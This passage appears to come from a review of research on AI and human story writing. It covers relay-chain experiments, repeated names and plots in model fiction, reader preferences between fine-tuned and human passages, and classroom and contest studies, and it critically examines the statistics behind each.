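Some of the variety in the human stories came from drafts that strayed from the prompt. One draft written for the same prompt about an AI described a young man sleeping on a bench. The next reviser turned his experience into an AI's first stream of consciousness. The story's rating for fitting the prompt rose from 4 to 5.75, and its creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. Revisions like this may help explain why diversity in all-human chains fell by 0.11 between the draft and the final version.

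### Six strangers are not an author

Nobody in the experiment wrote a story alone, so the 0.75-point gap in creativity does not show that GPT-4 Turbo wrote more creative stories than a person working alone would have. Six strangers worked in turn on each all-human story, and they could not ask each other what they had meant. A writer could misunderstand the plan, and a reviser could cut a detail that the ending depended on.

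Handovers caused less trouble in the all-AI chains. Each stage used a new copy of the model with no memory of the earlier stages, but every copy had the same tendencies. The people in an all-human chain differed more in how they wrote and what they preferred.

The missing comparison is a group in which one person does all six jobs. Researchers who study cultural change use such controls. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) compared chains and groups with individuals who worked on the same task for longer or repeatedly. A control like this for stories would show how much the handovers reduced creativity and increased variety.

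The model's settings probably exaggerated the gap in diversity. Li, Hu and colleagues ran it at a fairly low temperature, which makes its word choices less random, and with the same random seed every time, which makes it more likely to give the same reply to the same request. All six AI planners for a given prompt received identical requests, so their plans were probably very similar. When the researchers reran the all-AI chains with a higher temperature and changing seeds, the stories were more diverse, but still less so than the all-human ones.

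### What people and AI changed

To examine what contributors did to each other's stories, Li, Hu and colleagues also divided each story into narrative elements, such as a character or a causal link. An element was anything whose removal would change a one-clause summary of the story. Grok 4.6, a model from xAI, then labelled what each contributor had done to each element. The table shows each common operation's share of all labels. A blank means that the researchers did not single out that operation for that kind of chain.

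| Operation | All-human chains | All-AI chains |
|---|---|---|
| Originate (add a new element) | 51% | 37% |
| Drop | 14% | – |
| Transform (change what an element is or does) | 8% | – |
| Paraphrase | – | 44% |
| Elaborate (add detail) | – | 10% |

One human reviser changed an ending that implied a woman falls from a cliff so that another character catches her. An AI reviser changed "rendering her unseen" to "shielding her from the eyes", which leaves the character just as invisible. The diversity of all-AI stories rose by 0.024 during revision, but this small gain may come from similar rewording rather than more varied plots.

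Because the shares of the labels add up to 100%, a model that rewords every sentence, and so gets many paraphrase labels, will have a lower share of new elements even if it adds as many as a person does. An automatic check confirmed that Grok's labels followed the codebook's format, but it didn't test whether human readers would have chosen the same labels.

Two studies in which people and models took turns writing a story support the general picture. In *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction*, Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen (2025) analysed more than 3,000 turns by visitors to a Danish science museum, who wrote 27 stories with a model. The visitors' passages were harder to predict from the story so far than the model's.

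Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate*, compared 36 stories by two people, 97 by a person and a model, and 80 by two copies of a model. They measured how strongly each passage influenced the next one, which they call uptake:

$$\text{uptake}=1-\frac{S(\text{next passage}\mid\text{story so far, this passage})}{S(\text{next passage}\mid\text{story so far})}$$

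*S* is surprise, a measure of how poorly a separate language model predicts the words. Suppose one writer introduces the birthday card and the other has the driver open it. The first passage makes the second much easier to predict, so uptake is high. If the second writer ignores the card, uptake is close to zero.

When people wrote with a model, the uptake of their passages was 30.0%, compared with 12.0% for the model's. Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues conclude that people introduce new material that persists, while models elaborate and stabilise the story. The comparison with the other pairs complicates this:

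| Uptake of a passage by | When a person wrote next | When a model wrote next |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 17.2% | 30.0% |
| A model | 12.0% | 38.4% |

Models built on another model's passage even more than on a person's. Much of the imbalance in mixed pairs therefore seems to come from models following whatever came before, rather than from human ideas being especially likely to last. Uptake is also measured only in the next passage, so an idea could score well and then be dropped. These studies had no reader ratings, so we don't know whether the surprising material made the stories better.

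### One kind of human job in an AI chain

If models mostly keep the elements they receive, a person's ideas should last longest when that person contributes them as plot. The four mixed conditions in Li, Hu and colleagues' experiment fit this expectation. The final diversity scores below are as published, and the draft scores are approximations calculated from the published changes.

| Human job | People per chain | Diversity of draft | Diversity of final story |
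|---|---|---|---|
| Revising | 2 | 0.17 | 0.401 |
| Planning | 1 | 0.40 | 0.358 |
| Writing | 1 | 0.35 | 0.278 |
| Reviewing | 2 | 0.19 | 0.214 |

One sentence in the paper attributes the 0.401 to reviewing, but it must mean revising. The same passage gives reviewing the lowest score, 0.214, and only the chains with human revisers gained 0.23 between draft and final version.

Having a human plan the story closed about half of the gap in diversity between all-AI and all-human chains. Stories drafted by humans were at first almost as diverse as those planned by humans, but they lost nearly twice as much diversity in the AI revisions that followed. The human writers had all worked from AI plans, so more of the variety in their drafts probably lay in the wording, which a paraphrasing model replaces. When a human writes the plan, the model chooses the wording but tends to keep the human's plot.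 Hosanagar and Ahn's students likewise wrote more varied stories when they kept control of the outline.

This explanation is plausible but not well tested. The published labels cover only the all-human and all-AI chains, so they don't show what happened to human plans in the mixed chains. Li, Hu and colleagues say that most elements of those plans survived and that AI revisers mostly ignored human reviewers' advice, but give no counts for either claim.

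Reviewing had no detectable effect on diversity. Reviewers could not change the text themselves, and they enjoyed their work less than writers did. These findings matter to anyone who plans to keep a "human in the loop" by having a person comment on AI drafts.

The top two places in the table are harder to compare. Chains with human revisers had two people, and a person always made the final revision. Chains with human planners had one person, followed by five AI stages. The advantage of revising could come from the job itself, the extra person or the lack of AI rewriting afterwards. Comparing the human-planned stories with stories taken after the first human revision would remove the difference in the number of people. Having a model rewrite the human reviser's final version would test whether the advantage depends on a person going last.

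### Is planning the best job for a person?

Li, Hu and colleagues conclude that human planning offers the best balance, because the resulting stories are as creative as all-AI stories and more diverse. The gain in diversity is large and clear, but the evidence on creativity is weaker.

Creativity ratings for human-planned stories did not differ significantly from those for either all-AI or all-human stories. Saying that human planning "preserved" AI-level creativity is therefore no more justified than saying it reduced creativity to the human level. The paper also says human revision lowered creativity, but the average rating for human-revised stories, 4.54, did not differ significantly from the all-AI average.

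With about 24 chains per condition, the experiment could miss big differences. The published margins of error imply that the standard deviation of final creativity scores between chains was roughly 0.6 to 1.1 points. If it was 0.7 for both human-planned and all-AI stories, the difference between their averages has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, more than half the gap between all-AI and all-human stories. The researchers also corrected for making 15 comparisons. At the strictest stage of that correction, they would have had only about an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as that gap.

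Researchers can run an **equivalence test** to show that two conditions are about equally creative. They decide beforehand the largest difference they would count as negligible, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. If that limit were 0.3 points and the true difference were zero, this experiment would have needed about 93 chains per condition for an 80% chance of passing the test, nearly four times as many as it had.

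The ranking of the four jobs also depends on how much one cares about diversity. Li, Hu and colleagues put creativity and diversity on a common scale by expressing each in standard deviations from its overall average, then combined them:

$$U=u\,Z_{\text{diversity}}+(1-u)\,Z_{\text{creativity}}$$

The weight *u* runs from 0, where only creativity counts, to 1, where only diversity does. The best human job changes along the way:

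| Weight on diversity (*u*) | Best human job |
|---|---|
| Below 0.199 | Reviewing |
| 0.199 to 0.502 | Planning |
| Above 0.502 | Revising |

Planning was the best job across about 30% of the range of weights, and revising across about 50%. When the two aims had equal weight, planning was best by a small margin. Adding contributors' enjoyment as a third aim changed the results slightly, mainly by making writing the best job when enjoyment had almost all the weight.

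The two points where the best job changes also let us estimate the average creativity of human-planned stories. At each of these points, two jobs have equal scores. Let *C* be the unknown average and *R* the standard deviation of creativity divided by that of diversity. The final averages for reviewing (5.33) and revising (4.54) then give two equations:

$$0.199\,(0.358-0.214)\,R=0.801\,(5.33-C)$$

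$$0.502\,(0.401-0.358)\,R=0.498\,(C-4.54)$$

Solving them gives *C* ≈ 4.97 and *R* ≈ 10. If the formula used the published averages, human-planned stories scored only 0.13 points below all-AI stories and 0.62 above all-human ones. This favours Li, Hu and colleagues' reading, but the margin of error is 0.4, so a human plan could still lower creativity by about half a point or raise it by a quarter of a point.

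Given the value of *R*, equal weights make a 0.1 increase in diversity count as much as a full point of creativity on the seven-point scale. This exchange rate results from how much the scores happened to vary across the six conditions, not from a deliberate choice. Without the very diverse all-human chains, diversity would vary less, each 0.1 would count for more, and revising would overtake planning at a lower weight. A publisher who wants one good story and a magazine editor who needs forty different ones would choose different rates.

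The formula leaves out how much human effort each role took. Planning took one person per chain, who had to write at least 60 words, while revising took two people, who each had to submit at least 100. Planning adds more variety per human contribution, which is an advantage when human time is scarce.

It is less certain that the planner has to be human. The AI plans were probably so alike that any source of varied plans might have produced much of the same gain. Li, Hu and colleagues gave the model different personas, as Wan and Kalman had done, and this made all-AI stories more diverse, though not as diverse as all-human ones. A more useful experiment would compare chains that start from these varied AI plans with chains that start from human plans, using a current model for the remaining steps in both.

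## Comparisons of finished stories by people and by AI

Many researchers compare stories written entirely by people with stories written entirely by models. These comparisons show which names, plots and sentences a model is likely to offer a writer. They don't show how a person's writing changes with the model's help, because the writer can reject or rework its suggestions.

### Elias and the lighthouse

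Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave five bare requests, such as "Write a story", to four small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. They gave each model each request 1,000 times, which produced 20,000 stories. In one of them, a man called Elias has kept an obsidian lighthouse for forty years and climbs 212 steps every night to tend a captured nebula.

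Hamilton and Mimno used another model to pick out the characters' names, places and professions, then chose eleven words that kept coming up. At least one of the eleven appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The table shows the five most common, with their frequency in 2,700 contemporary novels for comparison.

| Word | Share of AI stories | Uses per million words, AI stories | Uses per million words, novels |
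|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 51.2% | 3,005 | 5.5 |
| Keeper | 48.1% | 1,495 | 7.2 |
| Elias | 26.5% | 2,428 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 16.7% | 5,200 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 13.1% | 1,221 | 0.0 |

The 88.3% figure is high partly because the researchers chose words that were already common in these stories. That choice doesn't explain why "Elias" appears about 900 times as often in these stories as in the novels. But the novelists were not responding to a prompt that left the subject open, and nobody asked a thousand people to "write a story" and counted how often lighthouses appeared.

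The Allen Institute publishes its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source of the eleven words. The words were rare in the web text that the institute's model first learned from. Later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and produce answers people prefer, included 78,958 stories, and only 3,053 used any of the words. Many of the others contained copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from such material and towards the few harmless stories left, but they have not tested this.

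Repeated names are fairly easy to fix. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, used 20 models to generate 44,782 stories in four languages. They measured the probability that two characters picked at random share a name:

$$SR=\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here *cᵢ* is the number of characters with name *i*, and *N* is the number of named characters. The probability averaged 7.3%. Banning the usual names made the models repeat new ones instead, and more of those were names that no real person has. When the software kept a running count of names across stories and favoured fresh ones, the probability fell to 0.4%. This changed the characters' names but may have left other repeated details, such as Elias's job as a lighthouse keeper.

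### Repeated plots

In Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!", a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. For *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the first part of the story and had it write 100 continuations. In 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left, and in 18 he tells him to take the second right. A bakery serves as a landmark in 16. None of the 100 continuations resembles Kafka's ending.

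To measure this kind of repetition, the researchers cut a story off after each short segment and had a model write 20 new continuations from that point. They then checked how many continuations repeated the plot of a later segment. If *p* is that share, the segment's score is

$$SG_i=\frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^j\ln p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^j}$$

where *i* is the segment, *j* is the point at which the story was cut, and λ is 0.9, which gives early cuts more weight. A higher score means that the model rarely comes up with the same plot turn. On 100 Reddit stories and television plot summaries, human writing scored higher than stories by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3, a model from Meta. LLaMA-3's plots also turned up often in GPT-4's continuations, so a writer would not have escaped them by switching between these two models.

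The size of the gap is hard to interpret. A plot turn that appears in one of 20 continuations at every cut scores 3.00, while one that never appears scores 13.82. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a share of zero has evidently been replaced with one in a million, which gives 13.82. A different replacement would have made the gap larger or smaller. The ranking of segments is more informative, and it correlated at 0.55 with four people's ratings of how surprising the segments were.

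The score also measures only whether a model can reproduce a human plot. It shows that people's stories differ from the models' stories, but not how much people's stories would differ from each other if they all continued the same text. Perhaps a hundred people continuing the Kafka story would also have sent the man to a bakery.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by different people with each other. They took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories from other users' premises, and chose two human stories for each. The two were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither author was likely to have influenced the other. Ten models also wrote two stories per prompt.

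Judges then read three stories on the same prompt and decided which of the other two had a plot closer to the first. On 100 of these sets, two human judges agreed 86% of the time. When the first story came from a model, they chose a story by a different model over a human one in 91.1% of judgments.

For the full set of 53,240 comparisons, the researchers had GPT-5 summarize each story's themes, actions and outcomes, then compared the embeddings of those summaries. The results agreed with the human judges 82% of the time. By this measure, a story was closer to another from the same source than to one from elsewhere between 80% and 90% of the time for most of the larger models, but only 30.8% of the time for people.

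The human figure is below the 50% expected by chance, which means that a person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. This can happen if AI stories sit near the average of human ones. For example, if human stories were spread evenly around a circle with every AI story at the centre, another human story would be closer to a given person's story than the AI stories were only if it lay within 60 degrees on either side. That range covers a third of the circle, so the figure for people would be 33%.

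So the 30.8% depends on the models used for comparison as well as on how varied people are. When GPT-5 judged the stories directly and the researchers kept only its most confident answers, the figure for the same human stories was 6.8% against four large models, 21.6% against medium-sized ones and 50.0% against three versions of one small model. The human judges' evidence on this point is weak. They preferred the model's story to the second human one in 8 of 11 sets, which is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 94%.

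The similarity also held between stories by different models. This comparison is needed because each model wrote both of its stories, while the human pair had two authors, and a single novelist repeats herself too. Across all the comparisons that began with an AI story and offered a human one, the human story was judged closer only 9.2% to 16.8% of the time, depending on the model.

Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier AI stories and told them to write something as different as possible. Each model repeated itself less, but AI stories remained closer to each other than to human ones. Raising the temperature made a clear difference only for a model that had not yet been trained on people's preferences. Further training may help. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) report in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* that their training raised diversity measures by more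 than 9% on average compared with other approaches.

### Are newer models more alike?

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When the models listed unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between answers from different companies' models (one minus cosine similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On 100 open-ended requests from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Some of those requests were for creative writing, but the paper did not report results for stories separately.

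*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed five families of freely downloadable models from 2024 to 2026 and found that the trend in similarity across families depends on the measure. Embeddings of whole answers moved 10.0% closer together across families, much as Patel and colleagues would predict. But when the study matched answers sentence by sentence, the distance grew by 9.6%. Sentence matching also agreed better with people's judgments of whether two answers meant the same (a correlation of 0.606, against 0.417 for whole-answer embeddings).

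The evidence that each model increasingly repeats itself is more consistent. Of the 22 measures that clearly changed within models, 17 showed less variety. If this holds for stories, people who all use the same model have more reason to worry about repetition than people who use different models.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) warn that answers to the same prompt have similar embeddings even when their ideas differ, because they share a subject. Between 20% and 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas passed a similarity threshold that earlier research had treated as a sign of convergence. This problem affects Thennal D K and Hatzel's comparison less, because their human stories answered the same prompts as the AI ones.

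### When a person writes the opening

One student project, *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing* by Ghods, Liu and colleagues, seems to contradict the findings that models write repetitive stories. It argues that models produce similar stories because they begin with almost nothing, which it calls a "cold-start problem", and that varied starting material fixes this.

The students first gave GPT-4o and three other models, all now old, short prompts from Reddit. As usual, the AI stories were more alike than the human ones. The students then gave the models the first half of each of 100 different human stories and had them write the rest. This time the similarity scores for human and AI writing overlapped completely. The results hardly changed when the models received 30% or 70% of each story.

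The stories ran to between 500 and 2,000 words, so even the shortest openings contained roughly 150 to 600 words of human writing, which is more than the paper's phrase "a small amount of context" suggests. The paper reports that a source of randomness worked as well as human text, but it leaves a test of random words without a story opening to future work.

A note on the first page says that the results reveal more about flaws in similarity measures than about homogenisation in general. One flaw is that the 100 openings already concerned different people in different places. Suppose the average difference between two stories is made up of two parts:

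$$D_{\text{story}}=D_{\text{subject}}+D_{\text{ending}}$$

If the subjects contribute 0.45 and the endings 0.05, the total is 0.50. A model that gave every story the same kind of ending would lower the total only to 0.45. With 100 stories and a rough measure, that drop could easily look like no change.

The students found that some sameness remained even with the human-written openings. About 30% of the human stories had a negative tone overall, whereas the models' writing tended to be more positive in both tests.

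Both results can hold because Xu and colleagues, like Thennal D K and Hatzel, compared stories that began from the same place, while Ghods and colleagues compared stories that began from different places. Kafka's opening was human and unusual, yet half of GPT-4's continuations sent the traveller down the second left. If a hundred writers each bring a different opening, their stories will have different subjects, but the model may still resolve them in similar ways. To test this, researchers could have people and models each continue the same set of openings many times, then compare the continuations of each opening separately.

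This suggests that, for writers who bring their own material, how much of the story they have already worked out matters. A premise sets the subject but leaves the plot to the model. A plan that includes the turning points and the ending leaves less room for the model's usual choices. Consistent with this, human plans kept much of their variety through five AI stages in the relay experiment by Li, Hu and colleagues. Planning doesn't remove every risk, since Jo and Raghavan's story writers had planned a plot and a resolution, and their AI-assisted stories still ended up somewhat more alike.

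The prompt, rather than the writer, may be able to supply the material. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports that average similarity among AI-written fiction fell from 0.682 to 0.580 when the prompts included individual author biographies. The same prompts also added instructions about genre, quality and planning, so the biographies may not account for the whole drop. Still, Wan and Kalman's personas also made AI plots more varied, while Thennal D K and Hatzel's instruction to be different, which gave the model nothing new to work from, had little effect.

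### Which text readers prefer

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested preferences between pairs of passages, so readers who see only one of these stories may still like it.

In one experiment, 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, the usual postgraduate training in creative writing, wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

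The researchers also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen texts so that its writing becomes more like them. They fine-tuned 30 versions of GPT-4o, each on one living author's books, leaving out the original passages on which the writing tasks were based.

The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of passages blind, one human and one AI. They chose the better-written passage or the one closer to the author's style. The writers never judged their own work.

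The paper reports the results as **odds ratios**. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. Here it compares the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. Readers had to choose one of the two, so if *p* is the probability of choosing AI,

$$OR=\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

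A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a higher ratio favours AI. If readers choose the AI passage 60% of the time, its odds are 1.5 and the human passage's odds are 0.67, which gives a ratio of 2.25. The ratio is the square of the AI passage's odds, so it makes the preference look stronger than the percentage does. In the last column below, the figures for fine-tuned text are the paper's own estimates, and those for prompted text are percentages calculated from the odds ratios.

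| AI text | Readers | Question | Odds ratio | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | MFA-trained | Style | 0.16 | 29% |
| Prompted | MFA-trained | Quality | 0.13 | 27% |
| Prompted | General | Style | 1.06 | 51% |
| Prompted | General | Quality | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | MFA-trained | Style | 8.16 | 74% |
| Fine-tuned | MFA-trained | Quality | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned | General | Style | 16.65 | 80% |
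| Fine-tuned | General | Quality | 5.42 | 70% |

When the AI text came from prompting alone, MFA-trained readers chose the human passage for quality nearly three times as often as the AI one, though the paper describes their preferences as "six- to eight-fold". General readers leaned towards the AI passage. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text, but the trained readers' preference on quality was slight (95% interval about 52% to 63%).

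Clichés may explain part of the disagreement. Trained readers tended to like passages less when AI-detection software could easily identify them as AI, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. General readers did not judge such passages more harshly. The software flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers may have disliked the clichés themselves, or they may have taken them as a sign of AI writing and disliked the passages for that reason.

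The writers were also the judges, so they may have favoured passages that handled the brief as they would have. This could have biased the first result, but it can't explain why they later preferred the fine-tuned text.

That second result rests on only 30 AI passages, one for each author. As in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the analysis apparently did not account for several readers judging the same passage, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Readers preferred the AI passage in more than half of the quality choices for 28 of the 30 authors, which suggests that the result for general readers does not depend on a few passages. This is weaker evidence about trained readers, who supplied only three of the 24 judgments on each pair.

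The experiment also tested a narrow skill. The brief supplied the events, so neither the writers nor the models had to invent a plot. The human writers were imitating someone else, which is seldom what they do best. Under these conditions, fine-tuning made the prose more appealing to readers who did not know they were choosing a machine's work, but nobody measured whether it would make a collection of stories more varied.

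### Four endings for Japanese stories

Asano and Bastos (2026), in *How Creative is AI writing?*, took the openings of 25 stories by professional and amateur Japanese writers and prepared four continuations of each. One was the author's own. ChatGPT-4 wrote another from the opening alone and a third from detailed instructions. People and AI wrote the fourth together, with AI generating about a quarter of the story.

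The collaborators were the stories' authors and the research team, which included one of those authors. They knew the original endings and could edit, select or rewrite ChatGPT's text as they liked. The 58 participants in the experiment only read the results. The researchers had recruited them for their backgrounds in writing or literature, and 62% reported actively working in these fields or having a relevant qualification.

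Readers ranked the four endings of each story blind. Asano and Bastos gave 10 points for first place, 7 for second, 4 for third and 1 for last, then added up the points over 25 stories. When the totals are converted back into average places, the results are close.

| Ending | Average total | Average place (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | 145.0 | 2.40 |
| Original human text | 139.6 | 2.47 |
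| AI, detailed instructions | 134.6 | 2.54 |
| AI, opening only | 130.7 | 2.59 |

Random ranking would have given every version an average rank of 2.5. The only clear difference was between the collaboration and the AI ending written from the opening alone, so the paper's tests don't fully support its statement that this AI ending did worse than all the others. The collaboration did not reliably beat the human original.

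Asano and Bastos put more weight on the spread of the scores. Some readers gave the human endings very high totals and others gave them very low ones, while totals for the collaborations stayed closer to the middle. They conclude that AI makes fiction more consistently acceptable without making it better. This is plausible, but some of the human "endings" were passages from early in longer works, and a few seemed to skip important events. That could have put off some readers for reasons unrelated to human style.

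The paper also says that the collaborations received the highest ratings for quality and the lowest for originality. But the readers only ranked the endings from best to worst and did not score originality. The claim about originality comes from two focus groups with seven people in all, some of whom found the collaborations polished but safe.

The collaborations also benefited from being second attempts by writers who already knew the story. If the writers had spent the same time revising their original endings without ChatGPT, readers might have liked those versions better too.

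## Professional writers, writing courses and work after AI help ends

Some of the Japanese writers who reworked ChatGPT's endings for Asano and Bastos are professionals, which is rare in this research. In most experiments, researchers pay online participants to write for less than an hour. Studies of trained writers, students and competition entrants are closer to the way people normally write stories, but most lack a good comparison group that wrote without AI.

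### What trained writers wanted from AI

For *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023), Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and colleagues recruited 17 emerging writers with formal training in creative writing, such as an MFA. The writers produced 30 stories of 1,000 to 4,000 words with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Each writer typed in a genre and a plot, which the model turned into a first draft. The writer could then edit the text directly or ask for changes in a chat window.

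The writers asked for help with planning, wording and reviewing, often moving between these tasks. They found the model most useful for rewriting individual paragraphs and commenting on drafts, and less useful as a source of ideas. They complained that its writing was repetitive and clichéd, lacked subtext and had predictable endings with a moral. The model also had trouble with darker subjects.

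The software may have encouraged these preferences. It came with ready-made prompts for richer imagery, extra dialogue and feedback, but none for planning. Writers also had to supply a plot before the model did anything, and someone who already has a plot has less need for ideas. The study had no group that wrote without AI, so it shows what trained writers liked about a 2023 model but not whether the model improved their stories.

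In *Fabula*, Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) asked writers to help shape a Google DeepMind story-writing app of the same name. The app divides a story into scenes and each scene into "beats", short passages in which something dramatically important happens. Writers can edit the text or change the plan, for example by making a character vanish in scene 4. To avoid clichés, the app can have its AI model list well-known stories to steer clear of.

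The team interviewed 18 writing experts and held writing sessions with 25 writers, then opened the app to more than 250. Published writers wanted to upload scripts they had already started, so that a television writer could try out new episodes. The team added this feature. These writers were partly asking for ideas, which the writers in 2023 had valued less, but they wanted ideas that continued their own material. Some writers objected to the assumption that one kind of story structure suits every culture.

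These findings concern the tool's design. The four questions Mirowski and colleagues set out do not include whether people write better stories with Fabula than without it.

### A competition in which everyone used AI

*Lessons Learned from Organizing a Literary Competition of Short Stories* (Rosa, Liegertová and Linc) describes three rounds of a Czech contest held between 2023 and 2025. The rounds had 74, 23 and 53 entrants, who had to use AI in some way and report how. In each round, six or seven judges read every story and ranked their favourites.

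In 2023, the stories with no reported human contribution all came last. In 2025, such stories came about 30th on average, and the best came 11th. Entrants who reported a smaller contribution from AI tended to rank higher in 2023 (a correlation of 0.36), but there was almost no such tendency in 2025 (0.09). Rosa and colleagues infer that a good story needs less human input each year. This is plausible, since the judges also saw a big improvement in 2025, but the difference between the two correlations is only about one and a half times its standard error, and the rounds had different themes.

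In more than ten of the 2023 stories, a group of young people finds an abandoned house in a dark forest and meets a mysterious figure inside. Four of the top five stories in 2024 took place in a library. Rosa and colleagues treat this as another sign of AI repetition, but the Municipal Library of Prague was one of the organisers, so some entrants may have chosen the setting to please it.

Rosa and colleagues also conclude that experienced writers get worse results when they involve AI directly in the writing. The contest can't show this, because every entry used AI and it had no unaided stories by the same people for comparison. Only 14% of the entrants in 2024 and 2025, about 11 people, described themselves as experienced writers, and their stories ranked about as well as everyone else's. AI may have cancelled out their advantage, or they may not have been much better to begin with. Rosa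 and colleagues noticed that experienced writers often fought with the model and rejected what it wrote, while beginners sometimes made a generated text worse by editing it too much.

### ChatGPT in a creative writing course

Bushnell and Harrison (2025), in *A New Muse*, studied students in two online fiction courses they taught at Oregon State University. Each student wrote three scenes about a character at work on the day something unusual happens. They wrote the first in week 7, without ChatGPT, and the second in week 8, using ChatGPT however they liked. They then watched three videos totaling less than 20 minutes, took a quiz and wrote the third scene. The videos advised them to use ChatGPT for brainstorming and for finding bland passages, but to make the choices and write the text themselves.

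Of the 46 students enrolled, 40 agreed to take part, but 9 of them did not submit all their scenes, which left 31 students and 93 scenes. Two experienced creative writing teachers, who did not teach these courses, scored the scenes blind for creativity from 1 to 7. Their scores never differed by more than a point, and they agreed on a final score for each scene.

The average scores were 3.61 without ChatGPT, 3.52 with it and 4.32 with ChatGPT after the lessons. The 0.71-point difference between writing without ChatGPT and writing with it after the lessons was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05, corrected for multiple comparisons).

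ChatGPT may not have caused this gain, because every student wrote the scenes in the same order. By the last one, they had done the exercise twice, finished a short story and heard advice on brainstorming and revision that could help with or without a chatbot. A comparison with students who took similar lessons but wrote without ChatGPT would have shown how much the chatbot added. Some students may also have ignored the advice. Bushnell and Harrison noticed that the last scenes were closer in style to the earlier ChatGPT scenes than to the unaided ones.

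They then divided the students by their scores for the unaided scene. The averages below come from the published scores.

| Score for unaided scene | Students | Unaided | With ChatGPT | With ChatGPT after lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2–3) | 15 | 2.53 | 3.47 | 4.13 |
| Middle (4) | 7 | 4.00 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| High (5–6) | 9 | 5.11 | 3.33 | 4.89 |

In an analysis they describe as exploratory, Bushnell and Harrison suggest that ChatGPT on its own helped weaker students and held back stronger ones. But they grouped students by the same score they used as the baseline for measuring change, so, as in Hosanagar and Ahn's study, some low scorers would probably have done better the next time anyway.

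This problem is serious in the published scores, where the correlation between a student's score for the unaided scene and for the first ChatGPT scene is −0.06. Since one score barely predicts the other, all three groups should average about 3.5 on the ChatGPT scene whatever their unaided scores, and they roughly did. Either ChatGPT removed the differences between students, or a single scene was too unreliable a measure to detect them. Having one group write two unaided scenes would have shown which explanation was right.

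The spread of the scores is better evidence that ChatGPT made the students' results more equal. The standard deviation fell from 1.20 in the unaided scenes to 0.77 in the first ChatGPT scenes, a drop that can't be explained by how the students were sorted. A test on the published scores gives a p-value of about 0.02. After the lessons, the standard deviation rose to 1.33, so the scenes varied in quality at least as much as the unaided ones.

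The students' own opinions differed from the judges'. Only 8 of the 31 students answered an optional survey. Six of them thought the unaided scene was their most creative, and two chose the scene they wrote after the lessons.

Bushnell and Harrison also write that the students showed "measurable creative growth". The students had ChatGPT when they wrote the higher-scoring scenes, so we don't know whether they had become more creative. A fourth scene without ChatGPT would have tested this.

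### A contest open to people and AI

In 2024, the University of California, Santa Barbara, ran a student contest for stories written by people, by AI or by both. Park (2026), the head judge, describes judging it in *Creative Writing and AI*. The contest had 16 human stories, 4 AI stories and 21 mixed ones. Park and two other judges read them all blind, and a mixed story won.

The winner, Rachel Chang, wrote about a robot in a desert. She asked the model Claude 3 Sonnet what a robot would find interesting about stargazing and built her plot from the answers. She wrote the draft in a mix of Chinese and English, had Claude translate it into English, and then revised it. She also used Claude to expand the descriptions of scenery and to keep the robot's tone mechanical.

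This contest did include unaided stories, but entrants chose their own writing method, so the groups may have differed in talent or effort. A win for a mixed story is also weak evidence that AI helped, because the mixed group had 21 of the 41 entries and would win 51% of the time even if the method made no difference. Park does not give average scores for the three groups.

All four AI stories finished in the middle of the ranking. If "middle" means the middle half, chance would put all four there about 6% of the time. This result and the narrow spread of the first ChatGPT scenes at Oregon State both suggest that AI writing tends to be consistently average, but four stories is a very small sample.

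Park concludes that it is "virtually impossible" to tell human and AI writing apart. All three judges had felt sure that AI had largely written an odd story about sea creatures, but a student had written it alone. They found one of the AI stories more natural. But Park doesn't report how many guesses were right, so we don't know how often the judges were mistaken. The name of one of the two characters in the AI story, Mara, was a clue, because Hamilton and Mimno found that name repeatedly in AI fiction.

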